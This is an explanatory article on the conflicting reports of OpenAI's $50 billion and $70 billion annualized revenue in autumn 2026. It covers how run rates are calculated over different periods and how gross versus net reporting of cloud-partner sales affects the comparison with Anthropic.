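# OpenAI's annualized revenue: the $50 billion and $70 billion figures of autumn 2026 and how to read them

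## What was reported about OpenAI's revenue in autumn 2026

OpenAI is the US company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In late September 2026, several news outlets reported that its annualized revenue, a measure of its current pace of sales, was nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times (FT) put it at close to $50 billion, citing documents that OpenAI had given to its investors. Both figures were for September. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so it published no quarterly accounts against which to check the figures. Within a day, reporters citing different unnamed sources had given different explanations for the $20 billion gap.

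### What OpenAI sells

OpenAI offers a free version of ChatGPT and sells monthly subscriptions to individuals and firms. It also charges software developers to use its models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests to the models. Developers pay per token, which is a short fragment of text. A subscription brings in the same amount every month until the customer cancels, but API revenue varies with use, so a customer who finds a cheaper model can cut their spending to almost nothing without cancelling anything.

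Advertising is newer and still small. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue at $1 billion in August 2026, about 2.5% of the company's total at the time. Sacra also estimates that enterprise customers account for more than half of revenue.

OpenAI also received revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI models to Azure cloud customers until about April 2026, when the two companies changed their agreement. OpenAI has not always counted such income in its headline figure. When it announced $10 billion in annual recurring revenue in June 2025, a spokesperson said the number covered consumer products, ChatGPT's business products and the API, and left out licensing revenue from Microsoft and large one-time deals. The software developer Simon Willison preserved that statement on his blog (Willison, in *OpenAI hits $10 billion in annual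 recurring revenue fueled by ChatGPT growth*). A person who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, said the figure that circulated in August 2026 did include the former Azure revenue.

### Recorded revenue, annualized revenue and ARR

Recorded revenue is what a company enters in its accounts for a past period under accounting rules. Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that takes in $1 billion in one month has a run rate of $12 billion. It has not received $12 billion, and will do so over the next year only if sales hold up.

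Suppose the same company took in $0.5 billion a month from January to June and $1 billion a month from July to December. Its recorded revenue for the year is $9 billion, while its run rate in December is $12 billion. Both numbers are correct. They differ because the company grew during the year, and faster growth would widen the gap.

OpenAI's results for 2025 show the same effect. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that annual recurring revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*. Recorded revenue for 2025 was about $13 billion. That figure is public because the technology critic Ed Zitron, who had earlier accused the company of inflating its sales, obtained OpenAI's audited accounts. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a blog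 post of June 2026, points out that the accounts confirmed the $13 billion.

Annual recurring revenue (ARR) was originally a narrower measure, used by sellers of subscription software for the yearly value of their active subscriptions. If $600 million of the $1 billion month came from subscriptions and $400 million from API usage, the original ARR would be twelve times $600 million, or $7.2 billion, while the run rate would still be $12 billion. Reporters covering AI companies seldom distinguish between the two. The Axios article that introduced the $70 billion figure uses "annual recurring revenue" in its headline and "annualized revenue run rate" in its text for the same number.

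Accounting rules define neither measure, so each company decides what to include. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, said OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, were in "an ARR accounting arms race" ahead of their stock market listings. He added, in Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*, that neither company's basis of reporting "would survive a Big Four audit". He was referring to the run rates, not the audited accounts.

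Journalists also misunderstand the term. In *FT*, an article in the Russian daily Kommersant, Рождественская (2026) wrote that the $50 billion figure came from extending OpenAI's results for the first nine months to the whole year. That cannot be right, because OpenAI would have had to take in $37.5 billion by the end of September. Sacra gives revenue of $5.7 billion for the first quarter and $6.7 billion for the second, which would leave about $25 billion for the third, nearly four times the second quarter's revenue.

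### Why the number leaks, and why investors watch it

Companies listed on a US exchange must publish their results every quarter, but private companies such as OpenAI do not have to. In June 2026, OpenAI submitted paperwork for a listing to the securities regulator confidentially, which allows the regulator to review the documents before the public sees them. OpenAI then postponed the listing until 2027 at the earliest, saying it wanted to focus on AI safety, according to the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨 (2026), in *OpenAI年化收入剑指700亿美元，企业业务成引擎*).

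OpenAI sometimes announces a sales figure publicly, as Friar did in January. More often, someone who has seen material meant for investors describes it to a reporter and asks not to be named. Many people had seen such material by autumn 2026, because OpenAI spent much of the season in talks with investors over a funding round that could value it at roughly $1.4 trillion. Investors also produce their own figures, by adjusting a company's numbers to compare them with a rival's or by calculating sales from a growth rate, and they share these in the same conversations as the company's numbers. A reporter who hears that "investors have been told" a figure may therefore be hearing the company's number or another investor's estimate.

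According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, investors treat the annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI and use it to justify spending on data centers and the rise in AI-related shares. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*, likewise calls the figures key to understanding demand for the most advanced models. Recorded revenue would be firmer evidence, but it is published later. OpenAI's annualized revenue doubled in the first seven or eight months of 2026, so last year's accounts are a poor guide to this year's business.

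### From $40 billion to "almost $70 billion"

In mid-August, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about to pass $40 billion. Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) relayed the report on 14 August and described OpenAI's rise as one of the quickest growth stories in history. The same day, PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026) described the $40 billion mark as already passed and noted that the run rate had roughly doubled since the end of 2025. According to Sacra, the run rate in mid-August was 35% higher than at the start of the quarter on 1 July.

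Anthropic first outsold OpenAI in the second quarter, when it recorded revenue of $11.5 billion against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Its annualized revenue passed $65 billion in July. On 3 September, Axios compared that figure with OpenAI's $40 billion in *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), but warned that the two were not directly comparable because the companies account differently for some sales through cloud partners. This difference was therefore public nearly four weeks before the $70 billion figure appeared.

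That figure also came from Axios, in a 29 September exclusive by Madison Mills (Mills (2026), in *Scoop*) that cited "sources familiar with the financials". She wrote that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the beginning of the third quarter, to almost $70 billion. Revenue from business customers had more than doubled over the same period, and OpenAI had added more consumer revenue during the quarter than in all of 2025. Mills noted that Axios had been unable to learn about the company's expenses, but the article gave no sign that the revenue figure was calculated differently from August's $40 billion figure.

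Reuters repeated the number, as did The Next Web, a technology news site, which cited Axios on 1 October. The number was already hard to reconcile with the August reports. If revenue had risen by 70% to almost $70 billion, it must have been about $41 billion at the start of July. But Bloomberg had reported only $40 billion in mid-August, after six weeks of rapid growth.

### The reports of 8 October

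On Thursday 8 October, the FT reported that OpenAI put its annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September. The FT cited documents shared with OpenAI's financial backers, which are stronger evidence than the unnamed sources cited on 29 September. It attributed the $70 billion figure to OpenAI investors who had tried to make "a direct comparison" with Anthropic. Shares in AI-related companies fell the same day, Wheatley (2026) reported in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*.

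Within hours, Reuters had its own source. Its story, published by KSL as *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, credits the FT with the first report and quotes a person familiar with the matter, who confirmed that OpenAI had told investors its annualized revenue for September was "almost $50 billion". The source said the discrepancy came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. OpenAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

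That afternoon, Mills (2026) explained in Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that the outlet's earlier $70 billion figure was based on information shared with investors who wanted to see OpenAI's sales calculated by Anthropic's method. Her sources called this an attempt to "gross up" the number, meaning to restate it as if OpenAI counted partners' sales in full.

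The business network CNBC gave a slightly different account. It had reported the earlier figure as $68 billion, and a person familiar with the matter now told the network that this included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with companies such as Nvidia, again for comparison with Anthropic. The mention of Nvidia is odd, because the other accounts describe cloud providers that resell models, and Nvidia is best known for supplying chips.

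Late that evening The Information also reported that OpenAI had told investors its run rate was approaching $50 billion, but it traced the earlier reports to an estimate by a single unnamed investor. The investor made the estimate after Friar said the run rate had grown by 70% from the end of June to the end of September.

The newsletter Newcomer also covered the gap in October, using it to draw attention to loose ARR figures and loose valuation arithmetic. Its author, the journalist Eric Newcomer, has long written about highly valued startups and had examined the case against OpenAI's $157 billion valuation two years earlier (Newcomer (2024), in *The Bear Case for OpenAI at $157 Billion*). The FT was the first to report the $50 billion figure.

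### Where the $70 billion came from

By the morning of 9 October, at least five news organizations had reported on the origin of the $70 billion figure. Dina (2026) collected most of these reports in *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*. The outlets agree that OpenAI's own figure for September was close to $50 billion, but disagree about who produced the higher one.

The FT attributed the $70 billion figure to investors, and The Information attributed it to a single investor. A source familiar with the documents told CNN that it did not come from OpenAI. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated a figure approaching $70 billion to investors at a separate event, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) also attributed the earlier indication to the company. Axios cited "information shared with investors"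 without specifying who had shared it. According to The Information, OpenAI did not dispute the earlier figures.

Reuters and The Information may both be roughly right. Friar may have given investors a growth rate, which one of them converted into a dollar figure, and people who heard that figure may have remembered it as something OpenAI had indicated. This is a guess, because the published accounts of Friar's statement give the growth rate but not her exact words or the occasion.

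The accounts also allow two explanations for the higher figure. Most of the sources say that somebody added partners' sales to OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's method. The Information's version suggests another possibility, that somebody applied a growth rate to the wrong starting figure. If the run rate was $40 billion in mid-August and had risen by 35% since the end of June, it was about $30 billion at the end of June. Growth of 70% from there gives roughly $50 billion, the figure in the FT's documents. Applying the 70% to the $40 billion from the August headlines instead gives $68 billion, exactly the figure that CNBC reported.

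No outlet has reported that the investor made this mistake, and the match may be a coincidence. If somebody added partners' sales, customers were spending some $20 billion a year on OpenAI's models beyond what the company counts, and the dispute is about who may call that money revenue. If somebody multiplied the wrong base instead, there were no such sales. The sources who spoke of a comparison with Anthropic were mostly anonymous, and several were close to the company or its investors, who had reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody had miscalculated. But they told at least four newsrooms much the same story. Both explanations may also be partly right, since the investor may have believed that the higher number was on Anthropic's basis without having any data on partners' sales.

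On 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year and had shared this forecast with investors in the funding talks. People familiar with the matter said that most of the increase would come from the enterprise business. OpenAI declined to comment. From that day, "$70 billion" could refer to a disputed figure for September or to a forecast for December, and Bloomberg's sources attribute only the forecast to OpenAI. Annualized revenue had to grow 40% in three months to meet the forecast from a base of $50 billion, but an outside estimate by the data vendor TickerTrends shows revenue nearly flat from early October to late November (TickerTrends (2026), in *TickerTrends Tracked a Slowdown in OpenAI's ARR Growth*).

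## Find out which period was multiplied

News reports of annualized revenue usually leave out how many days of sales the figure is based on. For OpenAI in early 2026, the figure reportedly differed by $5 billion depending on whether it was based on four ordinary weeks or one good week.

### How the period changes the result

A company that takes in R dollars over d days has a run rate of R × 365/d. Finance teams mostly use round multipliers instead: 4 for a quarter, 12 for a month, 13 for four weeks, 52 for a week, or 365 for a day. These all give nearly the same answer when sales are constant, but real sales vary, and one unusual day affects the result more when the period is shorter.

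The table uses an invented company that sells $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. The last column shows the result if one day in the period brings in $30 million instead. That day raises the company's true total for the year to $3.67 billion.

| Method | Days covered | Steady sales | One day at triple sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter (92 days) × 4 | 368 | $3.68 billion | $3.76 billion |
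| Month (30 days) × 12 | 360 | $3.60 billion | $3.84 billion |
| Four weeks × 13 | 364 | $3.64 billion | $3.90 billion |
| Four weeks × 12 | 336 | $3.36 billion | $3.60 billion |
| Week × 52 | 364 | $3.64 billion | $4.68 billion |
| Day × 365 | 365 | $3.65 billion | $10.95 billion |

Long periods have a weakness too, because they lag behind growth. If a company grows 5% a month, its last quarter times 4 comes out about 5% below its last month times 12. At 40% a month, the shortfall is about 25%. Anthropic grew at roughly that rate in early 2026. Its run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May, according to company announcements that Willison (2026) collected. A company growing that fast has a legitimate reason to prefer a short period, but a short period also makes revenue look higher if the company has just had a good week.

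Calendar months add a smaller distortion because they differ in length. The invented company's monthly revenue times 12 would be $3.36 billion in February and $3.72 billion in March, a rise of 11% with no new customers. The distortion affects revenue that builds up by the day, such as API usage and advertising. It matters less for subscriptions, since a monthly plan costs the same in February as in March.

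### Four weeks times 12

According to *OpenAI's annual revenue exceeds 25 billion dollars, Anthropic closing the gap*, published by the news site GMT8 Press in March 2026, OpenAI calculated its annualized revenue by multiplying the past four weeks' income by 12. Insiders put the figure at more than $25 billion at the end of February. It would have been around $30 billion if OpenAI had used only its peak week.

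Multiplying four weeks of revenue by 12 covers only 48 weeks, so the result leaves out 29 days of the year and is about 8% low. Multiplying by the usual 13 would have given $27.1 billion.

The $30 billion figure is plausible on this arithmetic. A $25 billion run rate divided by 12 is about $2.08 billion in four weeks, or $521 million a week. A $30 billion run rate divided by 52 is $577 million in the peak week, 11% above that average. Of the $5 billion difference, about $2.1 billion therefore comes from the missing four weeks and $2.9 billion from stronger sales.

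The evidence for the method is thin. The article names no source, and it reads like a machine translation (it credits Anthropic's growth to models for "processing encoding tasks", presumably coding). RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*, which relays a report by The Information, gives the same $25 billion figure and 17% rise from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025, but doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated them.

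The insiders may instead have been describing the ordinary monthly method. February 2026 had 28 days, so at the end of that month "the past four weeks times 12" gives the same result as "the past month times 12". In that case, only the February figure was 8% low, and growth since December was faster than it looked. If OpenAI multiplied revenue from the 31 days of December and the 28 days of February by 12, a 17% rise in the run rate would mean a rise of up to 29% in sales per day. The actual increase would be smaller, because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from subscriptions at a fixed monthly price.

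Neither reading explains much of the autumn's $20 billion gap. If OpenAI still multiplied four weeks' sales by 12 in September, its corrected figure would be about $54 billion instead of $50 billion. Getting from there to $70 billion by annualizing a single strong week would require a week with sales 29% above average, and February's peak week was only 11% above.

### What OpenAI has said it counts

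In June 2025, OpenAI's spokesperson said the $10 billion figure excluded Microsoft licensing revenue and large one-time deals. A run rate should exclude one-time deals. If a company sells a single $100 million license in March and multiplies that month's revenue by 12, the license adds $1.2 billion to the annualized figure, $1.1 billion of which the company will never receive. Excluding Microsoft licensing revenue also lowered the figure, so the definition was fairly cautious. But in Willison's extract from the report, the spokesperson explains which products were counted, not which period was multiplied.

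Reporters have sometimes specified the period themselves. In June 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion. The Information defined the term as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. By that definition, OpenAI was taking in about $283 million a month.

Ed Zitron doubted that OpenAI kept to this. In his newsletter, Where's Your Ed At (2025), he noted that the June 2025 announcement seemed to describe OpenAI's position on the day rather than over the month of May. He suspected that OpenAI had taken the monthly value of all subscriptions and contracts in force on 9 June and multiplied it by 12, which he considered improper. Software companies have always calculated ARR for subscriptions in much the same way. The method suits the API much less well, because a pay-per-token customer has no fixed monthly value to multiply.

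Zitron also objected to two reports from that summer. The Information put annualized revenue at $12 billion at the end of July 2025, and within days the New York Times put it at $13 billion. He argued that both could be true only if someone was moving the start of a 30-day period to get a better result. That is possible, but there are more innocent explanations. If revenue grew 9.5% a month, as Zitron himself estimated, the pace on the last day of July would have been nearly 5% above the month's average, or close to $12.6 billion, which a source could easily round up to $13 billion. Multiplying $1 billion of four-week revenue by either 12 or 13 would also produce exactly these two figures.

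His suspicion led him to underestimate OpenAI's revenue. He expected the company to finish 2025 with a run rate of around $18 billion and about $11.9 billion in revenue for the year. It finished with a run rate of $21.4 billion and recorded about $13 billion in revenue.

The most recent description is from December 2026. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualized revenue has two parts. One is the money from active subscriptions in a given period, such as a month or quarter. The other is a yearly projection of customer usage, which OpenAI bases on recent data.

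Anthropic reportedly splits its figure in a similar way, using a more exact formula. Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), learned the formula from a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay for what they use by 13, multiplies monthly subscription income by 12, and adds the two. If usage brought in $1 billion over 28 days and subscriptions $800 million over a month, the run rate would be $13 billion plus $9.6 billion, or $22.6 billion.

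Each part of that formula covers a full year. The 28-day window also suits usage because it always contains four of each weekday, while a calendar month may have four weekends or five, and office workers use these products less on Saturdays. If the Wall Street Journal's description is right, OpenAI may do much the same. But "a month or a quarter" and "recent usage data" don't specify how long the periods are or whether OpenAI uses the same ones every time.

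### Subscriptions, usage and the word "recurring"

Subscription revenue was called "recurring" because a firm that has signed for 500 software licenses will pay for 500 again next month unless it acts to stop. Usage-based revenue doesn't repeat by default, because customers pay only for what they use.

Anthropic depends more heavily on usage than OpenAI does. Asked how recurring Anthropic's revenue was, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said it looked "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, he said that enterprise customers brought in roughly 80% of revenue, and that more than 1,000 customers were spending over $1 million a year on an annualized basis as of April. Rolfes has reason to call this revenue repeatable, because companies that have built a model into their daily work tend to keep paying for it. He also expects consumption pricing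 to replace subscriptions. If he is right, even less of the industry's revenue will be recurring in the original sense.

Multiplying a month's subscription revenue by 12 can also mislead, because it assumes that nobody cancels or that new subscribers exactly replace those who do. Where's Your Ed At adds that students may drop ChatGPT over the summer, in which case a figure based on May would overstate July. Zitron conceded that he had no data to show this. He also accepted that private software companies commonly use ARR and that there is nothing inherently wrong with it, but he objected to readers taking a month's sales for a year's.

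How wrong that reading is depends on growth. If the latest month's revenue is m, the run rate is 12m, regardless of revenue in any other month. If revenue then grows 5% a month, the next twelve months bring in m × (1.05 + 1.05² + … + 1.05¹²), or about 16.7m. If it shrinks 5% a month, they bring in about 8.7m. If the monthly rate was also steady over the past year, applying it backwards from m gives that year's revenue.

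| Monthly change | Past 12 months | Run rate | Next 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5% | 9.3m | 12m | 16.7m |
| Flat | 12m | 12m | 12m |
| Shrinks 5% | 16.2m | 12m | 8.7m |

For a run rate of $50 billion, monthly revenue m is $4.17 billion. Revenue over the following year could be $69.6 billion if sales grow or $36.4 billion if they fall, and the run rate alone doesn't show which is more likely.

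The table also shows the best argument for run rates. The growing company's revenue over the past year was 9.3m, well below its current annual pace, and the run rate is closer to what is coming. When growth is faster, past revenue is almost useless as a guide. Anthropic's run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 implies sales of some $750 million in December. By May it was taking in about $3.9 billion a month. An investor who looked only at the 2025 accounts would have been valuing a company a fraction of the size. Mills takes the stricter view that annualized figures suit early-stage startups, while investors in listed companies will want actual revenue. But investors need both figures when a company's sales multiply within months.

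The argument holds only while revenue keeps growing. OpenAI grew by 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and then its growth stalled. The Wall Street Journal's sources said its run rate was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. They largely blamed a disappointing reception for its GPT-6.2 model and said that customers had not increased their spending, which can stall growth even if no customer cancels.

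The newspaper's description of OpenAI's method uses the word "projection", which could mean either of two calculations. If OpenAI scales recent usage up to a year, the usage part of its figure is 12m. If it forecasts usage with growth of 5% a month, the same arithmetic gives 16.7m, which is 39% more. If usage made up $20 billion of a $50 billion run rate under the first method, the second would add nearly $8 billion without any change in sales.

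### The Cyber Monday advertising figure

Advertising, OpenAI's smallest business, provides the clearest example of a doubtful period. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in early 2026, and OpenAI has since published a series of run rates for them. By April, after less than two months, the pilot had reached $100 million in "annual recurring revenue". Advertisers buy campaigns, not subscriptions, so little of this revenue is recurring. The figure equals a little over $8 million a month. On 31 August, OpenAI announced an annualized run rate of $1 billion in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026).

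In early December, Sarah Friar told an AI industry event that the annualized run rate of ChatGPT ads had risen from $2 billion before the holiday period to $3 billion after the spike on Cyber Monday, 30 November. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) paraphrases her remarks and does not give how many days of revenue the figure is based on.

Cyber Monday is the Monday after Thanksgiving, when US online shops hold large sales. Americans spent $15.6 billion online that day, the most on record for a single day, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Multiplying that by 365 gives $5.7 trillion, which is more than shoppers can have spent online in 2026, because they spent less on every other day of the year. Brands also spend more on promotion that day and compete for the same ad space, so a company that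 sells ads can expect higher demand and higher prices.

Daily revenue gives a rough limit on how long the period behind the $3 billion could have been. At a $2 billion run rate, ChatGPT's ads bring in about $5.5 million a day. If Friar's figure was Cyber Monday times 365, the day brought in $8.2 million, or one and a half times the normal amount, which is easy to believe. If it was the week ending on Cyber Monday times 52, and the other six days were normal, Cyber Monday brought in about $25 million, or four and a half times normal. That is a lot, although the week also included Black Friday, which would have accounted for some of the increase. If it was November times 12, and the other days were normal, Cyber Monday would have had to bring in about $91 million, nearly 17 times normal.

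A single day is therefore the easiest fit, and a full month is very hard to reconcile with a figure that jumped after one spike. The calculation assumes that the business was not otherwise growing quickly. It had doubled in about three months, so some of the third billion may be ordinary growth. But EconoTimes published its report on 4 December, so Friar had at most a few days of sales after Cyber Monday, too few to know whether the higher pace would last. A figure for the second half of January, after the holiday campaigns have ended, would show whether it did.

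The $3 billion is also easy to confuse with OpenAI's advertising targets, which are for money received over a whole year. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reports that in April OpenAI told investors to expect $2.5 billion in advertising revenue in 2026 and $11 billion in 2027. The $3 billion figure therefore doesn't show that the company has beaten its 2026 target.

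The published run rates allow a rough estimate of that money. If the annualized pace climbed evenly from $100 million at the start of April to $1 billion at the end of August, revenue over those five months was about $230 million. An even climb to $2 billion by the end of November adds $375 million. A generous assumption of the full $3 billion pace throughout December adds another $250 million. The total is about $850 million, or a third of the target.

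The increase from $2 billion to $3 billion is only 2% of a $50 billion run rate, but it came at a useful time. That same week, an OpenAI spokesman responded to the Wall Street Journal's report of flat revenue by saying that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly".

### Questions to ask of a run rate

- How many days of sales went into the figure, and on what date did they end?
- What did the company multiply them by, and does the result cover a full year?
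- Did anything unusual happen in those days, such as a holiday, a product launch or a single very large deal?
- How much of the total comes from subscriptions, and how much from usage or advertising?
- Did the company scale up past usage, or forecast future usage with growth built in?
- Did it calculate the earlier figure in the same way? A growth rate between a four-week figure and a one-week figure means very little.

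Most news reports answer at most one or two of these. If a report gives no period, the safest course is to divide by 12. "OpenAI has $50 billion in annualized revenue" then becomes "OpenAI recently took in about $4.2 billion in a month", a more modest claim that readers can eventually check against the company's accounts.

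## Find out whether partners' sales are counted in full

Most people who explained OpenAI's $20 billion gap to reporters in October blamed partner sales, which are sales of a lab's models through another company, usually a cloud provider. Under gross reporting, a lab counts everything the customer pays as revenue and the partner's cut as a cost, while under net reporting it counts only the share it receives. Anthropic uses gross reporting for its cloud sales, and OpenAI has used net reporting for at least some of its own.

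Outsiders can check whether this difference explains the gap, because switching to gross reporting adds $20 billion only if partner sales are a certain size, and there is some evidence of their actual size.

### A $100 sale through a cloud provider

Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, explained the difference to Axios with the example of a customer who pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. Under its method, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, Mills reported. A lab that reports net excludes the cut from its revenue.

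McKenna's example doesn't give the size of the cut, and the effect depends heavily on it. The table uses two invented deals.

| | Partner keeps $20 | Partner keeps $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue under gross reporting | $100 | $100 |
| Partner's cut, recorded as an expense | $20 | $80 |
| Revenue under net reporting | $80 | $20 |
| Money left for the lab under either method | $80 | $20 |

If the partner keeps $20 of a $100 sale, gross revenue is 25% higher than net revenue, and if it keeps $80, gross revenue is five times net revenue. The lab keeps the same amount of money under either method, but its profit is a smaller percentage of gross revenue than of net revenue, which affects how investors value the company.

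### The test in the accounting rules

US companies can't simply choose the larger number, because the revenue standard in US accounting rules (GAAP), ASC 606, determines which one they record. When two companies are involved in a sale, each has to work out whether it is the principal or an agent. A principal has promised to provide the service itself and records the gross amount. An agent has promised to arrange for someone else to provide it and records only its fee or commission.

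A company is the principal if it controls the service before the customer receives it. Control is easy to judge for a box in a warehouse, but harder for an AI model's answer, which doesn't exist until the customer sends a request. A company can control a service that somebody else performs, as long as it can direct them to act on its behalf. In one of the standard's examples, an office maintenance company sends a subcontractor to its client's building. The maintenance company is the principal because it signed the contract with the client and chooses who does the work.

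ASC 606 lists three signs of control:

- The company is mainly responsible for delivering the service and for making sure it is acceptable to the customer.
- It bears inventory risk, which means that it loses money if it has committed to buy something and no customer wants it.
- It is free to set the price.

No single factor determines whether a company is the principal or an agent. In another of the standard's examples, a company buys airline tickets in advance, must pay for them even if it can't resell them, and sets its own prices. It is the principal and records the full fare, even though the airline flies the plane. A website that passes orders to suppliers for a 10% commission is an agent if the suppliers set the prices and ship the goods.

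A company isn't the principal in a sale just because it sends the invoice. This matters for AI models because customers who buy them through a cloud provider usually pay for them as part of their cloud bill.

A lab can also license its model to a cloud provider, which then sells its own service. In this case the lab is neither principal nor agent toward the final customer, because its customer is the cloud provider and its revenue is the royalty. In the accounts this looks just like net reporting, since only the lab's share appears.

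### How Anthropic counts cloud sales

Anthropic considers itself the principal in every sale of its Claude models through a cloud partner. It books all sales through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google as its own revenue and records the providers' shares as sales and marketing costs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO*, which summarizes reporting by The Information.

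Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon shows the case for this treatment. AWS runs Bedrock, a service on which customers choose among models from several developers. Anthropic is the seller of record for Claude on Bedrock, as Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix Drive AWS Margins Higher While Peers Lag*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The public terms name Anthropic as the seller, and Anthropic's own conditions govern how customers may use the model. AWS bills customers and supplies the computers in return for a share of the revenue and an infrastructure fee, much like the rent it charges for ordinary computing.

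On those terms AWS resembles the subcontractor in the office maintenance example, because Anthropic is responsible for the product and AWS provides the machines it runs on. Anthropic's supporters could add that a customer who spends $100 on Claude shows the same demand whether they buy it through Amazon or directly from Anthropic.

Inventory risk is less favorable to Anthropic. The closest thing to unsold stock in this business is idle chips, and on Bedrock AWS bears much of that risk. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say one benefit to the lab is access to computing capacity without an expensive multi-year contract. AWS takes more risk than it would by renting out the same chips under a fixed contract, because nobody guarantees its revenue. Who sets prices depends on the contract between AWS and Anthropic.

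Regulators sometimes disagree with a company's answer. The discount-voucher company Groupon faced the same question under an older version of the rules. It counted the full price of its vouchers as revenue, including the share it owed to restaurants and shops. In 2011, while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was reviewing its listing documents, Groupon switched to net reporting, which leaves out that share. The change reduced its reported revenue for 2010 from $713 million to $313 million.

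Anthropic's review began later. On 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document required before a public share sale. According to the cover, the information is incomplete and may change. The press descriptions of Anthropic's accounting quoted here all predate the filing. They can be checked against the revenue note in the accounts, where a company has to describe its policy. Axios expected the SEC to release its correspondence with Anthropic as well, which should include the company's arguments for its accounting treatment.

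Net reporting would make a fairly small difference to Anthropic. A source familiar with its finances told Axios that its revenue would fall by about 6% to 10%. On July's $65 billion run rate, that would be a drop of $3.9 billion to $6.5 billion.

The range is a single unnamed source's estimate, and it isn't clear what the source subtracted. Suppose AWS keeps $30 of a $100 sale as an infrastructure fee and $10 as its share of the revenue. Subtracting only the revenue share leaves Anthropic with $90, while subtracting both leaves it with $60. The $60 figure is the fairer comparison with OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI used to report only the share of Azure sales it received after Microsoft had kept the rest, including the money for running the models.

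Estimates of Bedrock's size suggest that the source may have subtracted more than a modest sales commission. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Bedrock at a $5.5 billion run rate in May, with at least 80% to 90% of customers using Anthropic's models. If spending followed the same pattern, Claude on Bedrock made up about 15% of the $30 billion run rate Anthropic had reached by the end of the first quarter. AWS would have to keep 40 cents of every dollar of those sales for net reporting to lower Anthropic's total by 6% through Bedrock alone. Including sales through Google and Microsoft would lower that share by an unknown amount.

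### How OpenAI counts them

OpenAI has treated Microsoft as the principal (the party making the sale) for sales on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. When a customer bought $1 of tokens there, OpenAI counted only its 20-cent cut, according to *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic counted the whole dollar for a similar sale. Axios reported that OpenAI considers net revenue, which includes only its own share, more accurate.

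The terms of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft support its choice to report net revenue. Microsoft holds a license to OpenAI's technology, and until April 2026 it had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models through its cloud. It sold them as an Azure service and kept 80% of the money. That looks much more like the licensing arrangement than like Anthropic's position on Bedrock. Net reporting also gives a better idea of how much money OpenAI can spend, since OpenAI never had any claim to Microsoft's 80%.

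From what outsiders know of the contracts, the labs' deals were different, and each lab may well have applied the rules correctly. Two remarks suggest instead that the labs made different judgments about similar deals. McKenna told Axios that two companies "with the same business model" can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts with customers and the case they make to the SEC. Lucas Ward, who runs the financial verification company Oath, called accounting "more of an art than a science".

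OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its own revenue, including revenue from customers who never use Azure. This is easily confused with the 20% that Microsoft paid OpenAI on Azure sales of its models under their old agreement. OpenAI reports its revenue before deducting its payment to Microsoft, so if a customer pays OpenAI $100 directly, OpenAI records $100 and later owes Microsoft $20. If the customer spent that $100 through Azure under the old agreement, OpenAI recorded $20. Only the Azure sale could be grossed up, because the direct sale is already counted in full. Anthropic has no agreement to share a percentage of all its revenue with a cloud provider, according to Muppidi's *The Math Behind Anthropic’s Mad Revenue Growth*.

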